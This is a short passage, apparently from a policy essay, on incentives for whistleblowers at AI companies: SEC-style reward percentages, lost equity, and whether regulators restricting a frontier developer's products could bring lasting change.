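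It is too early to judge whether AI workers' job prospects outweigh their equity and their dependence on a small industry. Rewards for AI whistleblowers are also untested. Beri and Baker recommend paying at least the 10 to 30 percent of penalties that the SEC pays, but a percentage of a small penalty would not replace an engineer's lost equity. Restricting a developer's products might produce lasting change, as restrictions may have done at Millstone, but no regulator has yet restricted a frontier developer for long enough to know.
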